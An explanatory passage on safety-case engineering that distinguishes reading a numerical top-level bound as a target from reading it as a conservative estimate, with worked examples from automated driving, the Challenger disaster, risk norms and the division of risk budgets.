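# Quantitative top-level claims in safety cases: reading the number as a target or as a conservative estimate

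## What a safety case is, and two ways to read the number at its top

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, cars, medical devices and military equipment, and researchers have begun to draft them for the most capable AI models. A regulator or customer can examine the reasoning before deciding whether a system may go into service.

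Some safety cases have a number at the top. For example, a carmaker might claim that the probability of its road-monitoring software causing a crash is at most one in a hundred million per hour of driving. This can mean that one in a hundred million is a limit the software has to meet, set before any testing. It can also mean that engineers tested the software and concluded from the results that the probability is no higher than this. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a reader can easily mistake an unchecked limit for a test result.

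### Claims, evidence and the diagram

The UK Ministry of Defence describes what it expects of a safety case in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for the teams that buy its equipment. A team begins the case at the concept stage, when it sets the safety requirements, and keeps revising it while the equipment is in service. The team has to show that its detailed requirements are enough to meet the higher-level ones they came from, and that a reader can trace each detailed requirement to its source.

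The argument is made up of claims, which are statements that are either true or false. The top-level claim is about the whole system or component. It usually covers too much for any one test to support, so the author breaks it into subclaims, and keeps breaking those down until each of the lowest ones, called leaf claims, is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test report or an accident record, to support it directly.

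Many engineers draw this hierarchy in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of a University of York project in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Each claim, called a goal, appears in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the goals below it support the goal above. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence. Solid-headed arrows run down from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows connect a goal to its context, such as the design document that defines "the system". The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

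One of SCSC's examples concerns an industrial press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. Two strategies support this goal: dealing with every operating hazard the analysts have identified, and showing compliance with the applicable standards and regulations. Each strategy leads to further goals. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for frontier AI, uses the same notation, GSN, in a diagram that runs from a top-level goal down to evidence about deceptive alignment, the hazard that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

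An arrow in GSN represents a strong claim that the supporting goals, if all true, are enough to establish the goal above them. The reader still has to judge whether they are enough, and SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. That judgment can be hard to make precisely when the claims are in words, such as "the hazards are under control". Numerical claims can be tested more strictly, because a reader can check the arithmetic that connects one level to the next.

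### A bound, and where it comes from

A bound is a number that a probability or a rate does not exceed. Suppose a commuter claims that the chance of arriving late for work on any morning is at most 5 percent, or P(late) ≤ γ with γ = 0.05. The claim is true if the real chance is 1 percent or exactly 5 percent, and false if it is 6 percent. A loose bound is therefore easier to defend than a tight one, and with γ = 1 the claim is always true but useless. A bound on a rate works the same way but needs a unit, as in "at most one late arrival per month".

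Now suppose that only a cancelled train or a missed bus connection can make the commuter late, and that their probabilities are at most 2 percent and 3 percent. Adding the two gives 5 percent. This sum is conservative, meaning that it errs towards overstating the risk, because it double-counts mornings when both happen. It is conservative only in that respect, and may well be too low if the railway's figures leave out half its cancellations.

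The 5 percent could have come about in two ways. Perhaps the employer tolerates lateness on one morning in twenty, and the commuter, still looking for a flat, allows 2 percent for the train and 3 percent for the bus and rejects any address where the services do worse. Or perhaps the commuter has lived in the same flat for years, looks up the records of both services, finds 2 and 3 percent, and adds them. A diagram of the argument would look the same either way, but a reader can't infer how often the services run late from how much lateness the employer tolerates, or the reverse.

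### The two readings of γ

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out this distinction for a perception component in a self-driving car, the part that turns camera, radar or laser data into a picture of the vehicle's surroundings. Such components usually rely on machine learning. The group, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, wanted to link two kinds of claim, which they illustrated with samples from an earlier template by Bloomfield and colleagues. One is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 percent confidence that this is true. The other is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template had no argument showing how the detector's 87 percent affects the crash rate.

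Their own template begins with this top-level claim about a component C:

$$P_C(\text{MCrash}) \le \gamma_C$$

The claim is that a snapshot taken at random from all the car's driving in the conditions its makers designed it for has a probability of at most γ_C of containing a crash caused by the component's misperceptions. The claim assumes that the rest of the car works as designed, so a crash caused by failed brakes does not count.

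Following a proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby, Salay and colleagues make every step inside the argument deductive: if the subclaims hold, the claim above them follows by mathematics. Uncertain inferences, such as the one from a sample of test images to future driving, occur only at the leaves. The first step sorts the possible crashes by the pattern of misperception behind them and requires that

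$$\gamma_C \ge \gamma_{res} + \sum_i \gamma_i$$

Here γ_i is the bound for crashes that pattern i causes, and the residual term γ_res covers crashes from patterns nobody has listed. Further formulas connect each γ_i to the bounds below it, down to error rates that engineers can measure on single frames of sensor data.

Formulas link the top of the argument to every leaf, so developers can start from either end, and Salay and colleagues give γ_C an interpretation for each. On the target reading, γ_C is a safety target that the component must achieve. They tie this reading to top-down development, in which developers take the target from the safety case for the whole car and divide it among the subclaims, and the shares become requirements on the component. On the estimate reading, γ_C is an upper estimate of the crash probability, which developers compute from the subclaims. This reading goes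 with bottom-up development, in which developers use test results to set bounds on the leaf claims, then use the formulas to carry those bounds up to the safety case for the car. From the same calculation, they can see which misperceptions and driving conditions contribute most to the risk and focus their effort there.

Both readings use the same inequality, but they start from different sides of it. If γ_C is a target, the left side is fixed, and someone has to choose among the many ways of dividing it that satisfy the formula. If γ_C is an estimate, the evidence fixes the right side, and the smallest defensible γ_C is the total of that side. Bad test results leave a target unchanged, but the claim is unsupported until the developers improve the component or free up some of the budget elsewhere. The same results raise an estimate, which leaves the developers with a weaker claim that they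 can still defend.

Even careful writers use one symbol for both the target and the estimate. In Salay and colleagues' worked example of a laser-based object detector, γ is at first the acceptable level determined by the car's main safety argument, but by the end it is a sum they computed from test data.

The order in which an author draws the diagram also does not determine whether the top-level number is a target or a conservative estimate. SCSC gives one method for building a GSN argument down from the top goal and another for building it up from the available evidence, and allows authors to combine them. An author who draws the boxes from the top down can still fill in the numbers from the bottom up.

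### "Necessarily very close to 1.0"

A famous case of confusion between the two readings is older than GSN. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), compared estimates from people at NASA and its contractors of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew. The estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher probabilities coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

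To estimate the reliability of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, the range safety officer studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid rockets and counted 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He said special care over parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had been unmanned. Since the shuttle carried people, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

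The sentence is reasonable as a target, since a vehicle with people in it needs to be far more reliable than one without, but it has almost no support as an estimate. A crew on board may lead engineers to inspect the boosters more carefully, which Feynman had already allowed for, but it does not otherwise change how often boosters fail. Yet the officials used the sentence as an estimate, to set aside an observed failure rate.

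Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021), describes the same substitution in NASA's formal risk studies. Citing a 1989 article by Bell and Esch, he writes that one study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, which NASA replaced with 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 based on "engineering judgment". According to Jones, NASA estimated the risk at whatever level people would find acceptable and did not verify the estimate.

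The estimates for the shuttle's main engines do not divide so neatly between engineers and managers. Management again gave 1 in 100,000, but engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, gave 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman calculated his own figure from the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission takes about 500 seconds of running, which makes the risk 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He treated that as the minimum for the engines as a whole, before adding the faults that engineers knew about and had not fixed. Readers can dispute his guess, but they can see every input. However, his figure is a lower bound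 on the risk, and reading the number as a conservative estimate requires an upper bound.

Feynman also found that NASA changed its limits when the evidence failed to meet them. The original rule for certifying an engine part required two samples to each run without failure for twice the time being certified. After inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, NASA changed the limit for those blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which the earliest crack had been found. Because this limit was set to fit the test results, it no longer worked as a target.

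The shuttle completed 133 missions and lost two, a loss rate of about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' figure than to management's. But the engineers may have been too hopeful about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) recalculated the risk for NASA with 30 years of hindsight and found that it did not improve appreciably during the first 25 flights but had fallen by almost an order of magnitude by the end of the program. According to a news report reposted on collectSPACE, a site for space enthusiasts, NASA's retrospective analysis put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 7 percent, so either NASA had been lucky or the retrospective figures are somewhat too high. Even so, they suggest that 1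 in 100 was too low for those years. The engineers' figure was a best guess, which can be too high or too low. An upper estimate of the kind that Salay and colleagues describe has to leave a margin for that error.

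## Writing the claim and laying out the argument under each reading

Readers could take the NASA officials' sentence about mission success as either a target or an estimate because it did not include the source of the probability. A numerical claim should include the event, the unit of exposure, the operating conditions, the assumptions about other components, the bound, and the source of the bound.

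### The parts of a numerical claim

The event is usually narrower than any error by the component. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the example of a car's camera component that reports whether there is a stop sign at an intersection. They count a failure only when the component misses a sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong, so reporting a sign that isn't there falls outside the claim. The event also needs a severity. Salay and colleagues treat every crash alike, but suggest that a developer who has to distinguish minor from fatal crashes could run parallel copies of the argument, one for each severity level.

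The unit of exposure is what the probability is "per". Kläs and colleagues explain that the safety standard IEC 61508 limits the failure rate of a function that runs continuously, such as collision avoidance. For a function that acts only on demand, such as a manual emergency shutdown, it limits the probability of failure per demand. Mixing up units can make a poor result look good. In the worked example by Salay and colleagues, the bound for one kind of crash, running into a stopped car, is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame of sensor data. The sensor produces ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the bound allows about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours of driving.

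The operating conditions are where and when the claim holds. The same worked example covers daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small German city, so its bound does not apply to snow or motorways. The mix of conditions matters too, because the probability is an average over all the driving. A car that spends more time in heavy traffic can have a different crash probability even if it never leaves the listed conditions.

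Assumptions about other components determine which failures the claim must cover. Salay and colleagues leave out failures elsewhere in the car, but they note that an author could instead assume a particular failure rate for the camera. The claim would then have to include crashes caused by camera failures.

Stating all this in the claim would make it very long, so authors usually keep the claim short and define its terms in the diagram's context boxes. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, does this for the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". One box identifies the pump by its design document, another defines routine use by the user's guide, and a third defines "adequately safe". For a numerical claim, a further box can give the source of the bound.

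Here is one claim about the stop-sign component, written for each reading. The target version is:

> On public streets in Germany, with the rest of the car working as designed, the component misses the stop sign without warning in at most 0.2 percent of images that contain one. *Source of the bound: the component's share of the limit for the car's stopping function.*

The estimate version is:

> On public streets in Germany, with the rest of the car working as designed, the component misses the stop sign without warning in at most 0.2 percent of images that contain one. *Source of the bound: a test on 100,000 representative images with stop signs, in which the component missed 148.*

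The 148 misses are invented, but Kläs and colleagues calculate that, at the very high confidence level they ask for, a test of this size supports a bound of 0.2 percent if there are fewer than 149 misses. Only the source differs between the two versions. Writing "must miss" in the target version would turn the claim into a requirement, which can't be true or false.

### The inequality behind both readings

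Let p be the true probability of the top-level event, and let p₁, …, pₙ be the true probabilities that the subclaims are about. The linking function f is the formula that connects them. The argument needs three premises:

- the formula is right about the true probabilities, so p ≤ f(p₁, …, pₙ);
- every subclaim is true, so each pᵢ is at most its bound γᵢ;
- f is monotonic, meaning that it never falls when one of its inputs rises.

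It follows that

$$p \le f(p_1, \dots, p_n) \le f(\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n)$$

The first step restates the first premise. The second step replaces each true probability with a number at least as large, which cannot lower the value of f.

Sums are monotonic, and so are products of numbers that are never negative. Salay and colleagues use a product to bound the crashes from a single pattern of misperception:

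$$\gamma_i \ge \gamma_{\text{situation}} \times \gamma_{\text{error}} \times \gamma_{\text{crash}}$$

The factors bound how often the dangerous driving situation arises, how often the component makes the relevant errors in that situation, and how often those errors then end in a crash. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula holds even if the events are not independent. An author with no evidence about the last factor can set it to 1, which assumes that the errors always cause a crash. The formula also depends on the subclaim that misperception never causes a crash in that situation without this pattern of errors, and this subclaim has no bound that the author can adjust. If it is false, the formula leaves out some crashes and the first premise fails.

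In these terms, an author with a target γ chooses γ₁, …, γₙ so that f(γ₁, …, γₙ) ≤ γ. An author making an estimate sets γ equal to f(γ₁, …, γₙ). The proof is the same, so a mistake in f invalidates both arguments.

### Why some quantities need a lower bound

Some inputs reduce the risk when they rise, so an upper bound on such an input does not help. Salay and colleagues run into a version of this problem when they divide scenes into crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 meters, and normal ones, which are the rest. They bound the rate of dangerous misperception in each group, multiply it by an upper bound on that group's share of scenes, and add the results. The share of normal scenes is 1 minus the share of crowded scenes, so an upper bound on the normal share requires a lower bound on the crowded share.

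In the test data, 3.5 percent of scenes were crowded, with a margin of 0.8 percentage points either way. The crowded share is then between 2.7 and 4.3 percent, so the normal share is at most 97.3 percent. The calculation uses the upper limit for both. These add up to 101.6 percent, which is impossible, but counting some scenes twice makes the estimate conservative.

An author who subtracted 4.3 from 100 instead would claim that at most 95.7 percent of scenes are normal, which is false if the true crowded share is 3 percent. The final sum would still be safe if crowded scenes carry the higher risk, because it would overstate their share, but the measurements do not show that they do. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of normal frames and 4.5 percent of crowded ones. Crowded scenes got the higher bound because there were only 67 frames of them, which made the margin for sampling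 error much wider. With a lower bound on the crowded share, the author does not need to know which group is more dangerous.

### What each argument still has to show

Dividing a target among subclaims gives no information about the component, even though the shares add up correctly. Each share is only a requirement until someone verifies the leaf claims. The target argument must therefore include a claim that the component achieves its target, supported by evidence at every leaf.

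It also needs a claim that the target was the right one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), whose template supplied the traffic-light claim in the previous section, describe the general problem. Safety case writers often replace the claim that a system has some property, such as safety, with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. This is legitimate only with a side claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Otherwise, the argument could accept a component that meets a badly chosen target but is still dangerous.

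When the number is a conservative estimate, the argument already contains the evidence for it but still needs to show that the risk is acceptable. A crash probability of at most one in a million per hour may be acceptable for one vehicle but not for another. The argument therefore needs a claim that the estimated bound γ is no higher than an acceptance criterion, which might come from a regulator, a standard or a comparison with human drivers. The criterion must apply to the same event under the same conditions as the estimate, and use the same unit.

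*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of such a comparison. An organization sets a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new AI system, estimates the system's risk score at 0.18 from tests and field data, and concludes that the system is acceptable for deployment. The example does not specify what event the score refers to, or whether it is per use, per year or per some other unit. A reader can't tell whether the two numbers measure the same thing, or whether 0.18 is an upper estimate or a best guess.

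### Target properly derived, target achieved

Kläs and colleagues build these extra claims into the argument by splitting their top-level claim in two. The first is that developers appropriately derived the component's target from the target for the whole system, and the second is that the component meets its own target. Objections to the target then have a separate place in the diagram from objections to the test results.

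They have little to say about the first branch. They assume that a target for the overall safety function exists and that traditional safety analyses can produce the component's target from it. The second branch is much more detailed, with subclaims about testing, use outside the intended conditions, detection of failures while the car is driving, and the quality of the test data. A formula combines the first three:

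$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{det}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

Here p_test is an upper bound, obtained from testing, on the failure probability within the intended conditions, and p_out is the probability that the car is outside those conditions, for example because it has crossed into France. The formula assumes that the component always fails outside them. The car detects a share p_det of failures in time, which lowers the risk, so the group uses a lower bound for p_det.

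In the stop-sign example, the limit on p_unsafe is fixed at 0.002. The group uses the formula to work out how high p_test may be, adding one consideration at a time:

| What the argument takes into account | Highest acceptable p_test |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| Also: the car is outside the intended conditions with probability 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Also: the car detects at least 30 percent of failures | 0.0021 |
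| Also: satellite positioning reveals most cases of driving abroad | 0.0025 |
| Also: 0.1 percent of the test images have wrong labels | 0.0015 |

The last row matters most for planning a test. One wrong label in a thousand uses up as much of the budget as the failure detection and the positioning check together add to it. Ignoring labeling errors would mean accepting a component that fails too often.

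This is the target reading, because the total is fixed and the developers solve for one leaf. But once they have test results, they can put the measured bounds into the same formula to get an estimate. The "achieved" branch is therefore an estimate argument with a comparison at the top.

The group adds a monotonicity condition to the formula, that p_det is no larger than 1 − p_out. Without it, a higher failure rate in testing could produce a lower estimate of the risk if p_det exceeded that limit. The condition is needed only because of a small error in the formula. The formula credits the car for detecting failures within the intended conditions, but calculates that credit as if the car were always within them. The correct expression is p_test(1 − p_out)(1 − p_det) + p_out, which is monotonic in p_test without the condition. The difference in the stop-sign example is about three in ten million,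 so none of the figures in the table changes.

Meeting a target may also not be enough. If a warning system addresses a very small risk, its target can be so lenient that developers could meet it while leaving in easily removable faults. In an earlier paper, Kläs and colleagues therefore added a parallel argument to the numerical one, claiming that developers reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

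### Deductive steps and inductive leaves

A reader can find the error in the formula because the step is supposed to follow mathematically. Rushby (2015) gives a similar main reason in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* for making every internal step of a safety case deductive. A reviewer of a deductive step only has to check whether the subclaims imply the claim, and can do this one step at a time without keeping the whole case in mind.

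An inductive step only makes its conclusion likely, so the reviewer has to judge how far the subclaims fall short of establishing it. Rushby argues that nobody can do this, because an author who knew what was missing would have added it as another subclaim, and an author who doesn't know can't say how much it matters. He thinks this tempts authors to add supporting claims "just in case". He proposes using inductive reasoning only at the leaves, where reviewers weigh the evidence and accept a claim once the evidence passes some threshold. How doubts about several such claims add up is a separate question.

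Rushby concedes that deductive steps may be hard to construct, and in 2015 he was unsure whether his proposal would be feasible in practice. He also considers an objection from the philosophy of science. The law that a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature fails if something rigid encases the bar, if someone is hammering one end flat, and in other cases that nobody can list in full. If even a law of physics has such exceptions, it seems dishonest to call a step in a safety case deductive. Rushby replies that calling the step inductive doesn't help reviewers judge how serious the unlisted exceptions are. An author who calls it deductive is saying "this is where we make our stand", which gives reviewers something definite to challenge.

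Graydon's objection in *Formal Assurance Arguments* is more practical. Safety cases commonly argue that the team looked for hazards adequately and that every hazard it found is under control, so all hazards are under control. An accident from a hazard nobody found would refute the conclusion, even if both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "the team found all the hazards" would make the step deductive, but Graydon says this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". He also surveyed 20 papers that proposed more formal arguments, including two by Rushby, and found no substantial evidence that formality had helped. Many of those papers were about symbolic logic or formal syntax, though, and an argument in plain English can be deductive too.

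Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, accepts that the doubt moves but thinks this is an improvement, because evidence can support the claim "the team found all the hazards". That evidence can include the method the team used, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked before. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", but they also allow for unfinished arguments. They suggest that an author who can't yet close a gap add an unsupported side claim reading "something missing here".

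Graydon is right that the induction does not go away, but moving it clearly helps in a numerical argument, because the author has to give the unknown hazards a number, called the residual term. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this term on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 percent. This is weak evidence, because the 0.6 percent is a share of crashes and needs converting into a probability per frame, and because the crashes involved human drivers, while a machine may crash in ways that people don't. But a reviewer can see exactly where the weak evidence enters the argument and how much the total depends on it.

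The deductive form can also hide a doubtful premise. One linking formula in the same worked example assumes that the detector's misses in successive frames are independent. The formula is correct if they are, but the group acknowledges that the detector may well miss an unusual-looking car in every frame. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion followed would approve this step, so the independence assumption needs to be a subclaim with its own evidence.

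Many writers on safety cases disagree with Rushby. Hawkins describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, in the tradition of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and thinks existing notations are good enough if authors use them better. Lee and colleagues argue that for AI systems, deduction needs stable premises and is rarely sufficient for emergent or probabilistic behavior. Their point about probabilistic behavior is a weak objection to the inequality above, because a claim that a probability is at most γ is either true or false, and such claims can support one another deductively.

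Keeping the premises stable is a more serious difficulty. The template by Salay and colleagues copes well when developers retrain the detector, because only the bounds on its single-frame error rates need new evidence, and the higher-level values can be recalculated with the same formulas. But if the developers also teach the car to avoid busy roads because the detector does badly there, the car will meet different situations, and the bounds on how often each situation arises will need new evidence too.

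## Setting a target and dividing it among components

Developers who start from a target need the number before they have any test results, so it has to come from outside the system. They can then divide it among hazards and components.

### Where the number comes from

In civil aviation, regulators set the limit on a failure's rate according to the severity of its worst credible outcome. A failure that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's workload counts as minor, and its limit is one in 1,000 flight hours, according to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. Catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, according to Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. The two limits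 differ by a factor of a million, so the choice of severity class can matter far more than care in dividing the limit among components.

The main car standards offer no such table. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in car electronics, grades hazards by integrity level, but as *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out, it states neither the acceptance criteria behind the levels nor how much risk reduction they require. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't recognize an unusual truck. It leaves the acceptance criterion to the developer and lists four rationales for choosing one. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the data that each requires:

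| Rationale | Basic idea | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Keep reducing the risk until further measures cost far more than they are worth | A study of which further measures are feasible |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | Add very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die | Mortality statistics for the market |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | Prevent more harm than the system causes | An analysis of how much risk the system removes |
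| At least as good overall (GAMAB) | Be no more dangerous than comparable existing systems | Statistics or acceptance criteria for those systems |

Betschinske and colleagues describe all four as quantitative. But ALARP is a poor source for a bound, because it is a rule for when developers may stop improving the system, and nobody knows in advance how much risk will remain at that point. Putze and colleagues likewise note that a criterion based on ALARP may not be an upper limit.

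Comparison with human drivers is easier to turn into a number. An automatic emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind may then run into it. In an example from ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues develop, this unneeded braking may happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions, A:

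$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometers and 200,000 collisions, B is 3 million kilometers, so the system may brake wrongly at most once in that distance. To make the target stricter, the developer uses the highest plausible value for M and the lowest for A, which makes B longer. The developer can also add a safety factor.

This criterion is conservative in treating every unneeded braking as a collision, since most would end harmlessly. But it is too lenient in another respect. It is meant to ensure that the system causes no more collisions than it could prevent, yet it counts every collision in the statistics as preventable, and no braking system could prevent them all. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for this.

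### The quantitative risk norm

Under a single limit on collisions, a dented bumper counts the same as a death. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020), Warg, Johansson and colleagues from the Swedish research institute RISE and several companies developing automated vehicles propose a separate maximum frequency for each class of consequence. The classes range from frightening a pedestrian, through damaged bodywork and light injuries, to deaths. The limits apply wherever the car is designed to drive.

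ISO 26262 usually involves listing combinations of hazards and driving situations and assessing how often each situation arises. Warg and colleagues think this method doesn't work for automated cars, because the number of situations is practically infinite and how often they arise depends on how the car drives. Weak brakes are dangerous when a human driver expects full braking, but an automated car that detects the problem can slow down and keep a longer following distance. They therefore divide the limits among types of incident, defined by what the car hits and how fast. Each type is given a maximum frequency, which becomes a top-level safety requirement regardless of how the car meets it.

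An incident type can use up budget in several classes. In the group's invented example, 70 percent of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones. Let f_k be the budget for incident type k, w_jk the share of those incidents that end in consequence class j, and F_j the limit for that class. The division has to satisfy

$$\sum_k w_{jk}\, f_k \le F_j \quad \text{for every class } j$$

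A budget of ten slow collisions per hundred million hours therefore uses up seven of the light injuries allowed in that time and three of the moderate ones. Faster collisions also cause moderate injuries. If slow and fast collisions together would exceed the limit for moderate injuries, the developers have to reduce the budget for one of them, and the car then has to meet a stricter requirement.

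Some divisions satisfy the formula but are unacceptable. If children were harder to avoid than adults, a developer could make the design easier by assigning the entire allowance for deaths to collisions with children. Warg and colleagues say this would hardly be acceptable even if total deaths were well below those caused by human drivers. They also expect the approach to be controversial, because it openly states how many people a developer may kill or injure per hour of operation. They reply that current standards allow such numbers too, but less visibly.

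Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, express the norm as a minimum mean time between accidents, which is 1 divided by the maximum frequency. Their figures for hitting a pedestrian are:

| Impact speed | Minimum mean time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours |
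| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

A million cars that each drive an hour a day drive a total of 365 million hours a year. The norm would allow this fleet ten of the slowest impacts every day, but only one of the fastest about every three years.

Krook and colleagues derive a requirement on the car by dividing the average time between encounters with a pedestrian on the road by the average time the norm requires between impacts. They assume one encounter every 10,000 hours on urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h. The norm allows one impact at 10 to 20 km/h per million hours, so at most 1 percent of encounters may end in such an impact. If 5 percent do when the car drives at 60 km/h, these impacts happen every 200,000 hours, which is five times too often. The developers can improve the car's braking or make it drive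 more slowly on those roads.

Warg and colleagues make the list of incident types complete by definition, so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren suggest a generic category for all "other" events. Like a residual term, this category completes the list, but it still needs a budget, and someone has to show that the budget is large enough. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* later develops the approach by turning the limits into constraints on the car's driving decisions. These constraints depend on the car's capabilities and the conditions around it.

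### Adding and multiplying

The total budget is the sum of the budgets for the different hazards, and this sum is conservative if two hazards can occur together.

Along a causal chain, the probabilities multiply. Another example in ISO 21448 starts from a limit A_H on the rate of some harm and works back to the highest tolerable rate of the behavior that causes it:

$$R_{\text{behavior}} = \frac{A_H}{P_{\text{situation}} \times P_{\text{uncontrolled}} \times P_{\text{severe}}}$$

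Suppose the limit is one injury per 100 million hours. A car is close behind in one of every ten unneeded brakings, one in five of the drivers behind can't stop in time, and half of those collisions injure someone. These invented probabilities multiply to 0.01, so the system may brake unnecessarily at most once per million hours.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in the standard's version. First, each probability should be conditional on everything earlier in the chain, but the standard conditions it only on the previous step. Second, the example assumes that field data can supply the probabilities, although a car's own route planning affects how often it meets a given situation. The third fault, which is the most relevant to dividing a target, is that the formula covers only one route to the harm. In their illustration, sheets of ice slide off a truck. An automated car might follow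 too closely because it can't see the ice, or swerve badly when the ice falls. Either way, the ice may hit the car and injure the people inside. If the developers gave each behavior the whole limit, these injuries could happen twice as often as the criterion allows. The developers need to multiply the probabilities along each route and then add the results.

Redundant parts can make a strict target much easier to meet because their failure probabilities can be multiplied. If two sensors fail independently and each misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times, both will miss it once in a million times. Warg and colleagues see this as an advantage of numerical budgets, because redundant sensing blocks can each have a target so lenient that ISO 26262 would assign them no integrity level. But the second sensor adds almost nothing when both fail for the same reason, such as fog.

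### Equal shares and cheaper shares

The rules for adding and multiplying can be used to check whether a division of the target is valid, but not whether it is sensible. In an invented example, the target is 100 crashes per billion hours, including a residual term of 10 for unlisted hazards. Three listed hazards share the other 90. Their current rates add up to 140, and the cost of halving the rate differs for each hazard.

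| | Current rate | Cost of halving | Equal shares | In proportion to current rates | Cheapest shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 80 | $6 million | 30 | 51 | 60 |
| Missed stopped car | 40 | $2 million | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Unneeded braking | 20 | $1 million | 30 | 13 | 10 |
| Unlisted hazards | unknown | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | | | **$9.3 million** | **$5.7 million** | **$5.5 million** |

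Equal shares are the most expensive because they require the pedestrian rate to fall from 80 to 30, which alone costs $8.5 million. Unneeded braking gets a share of 30 but needs only 20, so a third of its share is unused.

The cheapest division follows from the cost of each improvement. Reducing a rate from r_i to γ_i takes log₂(r_i/γ_i) halvings, so if each halving costs c_i, the total cost is

$$\sum_i c_i \log_2 \frac{r_i}{\gamma_i}$$

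At the minimum, moving a little budget from one hazard to another no longer saves money. This is true when c_i/γ_i is the same for every hazard, so the shares are proportional to the costs of halving, here 6 to 2 to 1. If the formula gives a hazard more than its current rate, the developers can cap its share at that rate and divide the rest among the other hazards in the same way.

Developers seldom know these costs in advance, and each halving tends to cost more than the last. Dividing in proportion to current rates requires less information and costs almost as little in this example, but it gives the largest budget to the hazard the system handles worst. Developers should treat any early division as provisional, as BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does.

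The residual term allows for 10 crashes from unlisted hazards. Reallocating that allowance to the listed hazards would save another $1.4 million, but it would require claiming that no unlisted hazard ever causes a crash.

### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

Pai gives a full derivation of an error rate on single images from a limit for an aircraft function. The function warns the crew when the taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area, using a neural network that detects no-entry signs in each image from a forward-facing camera. Pilots already watch for these signs, so the warning is only a backup and its failure counts as minor.

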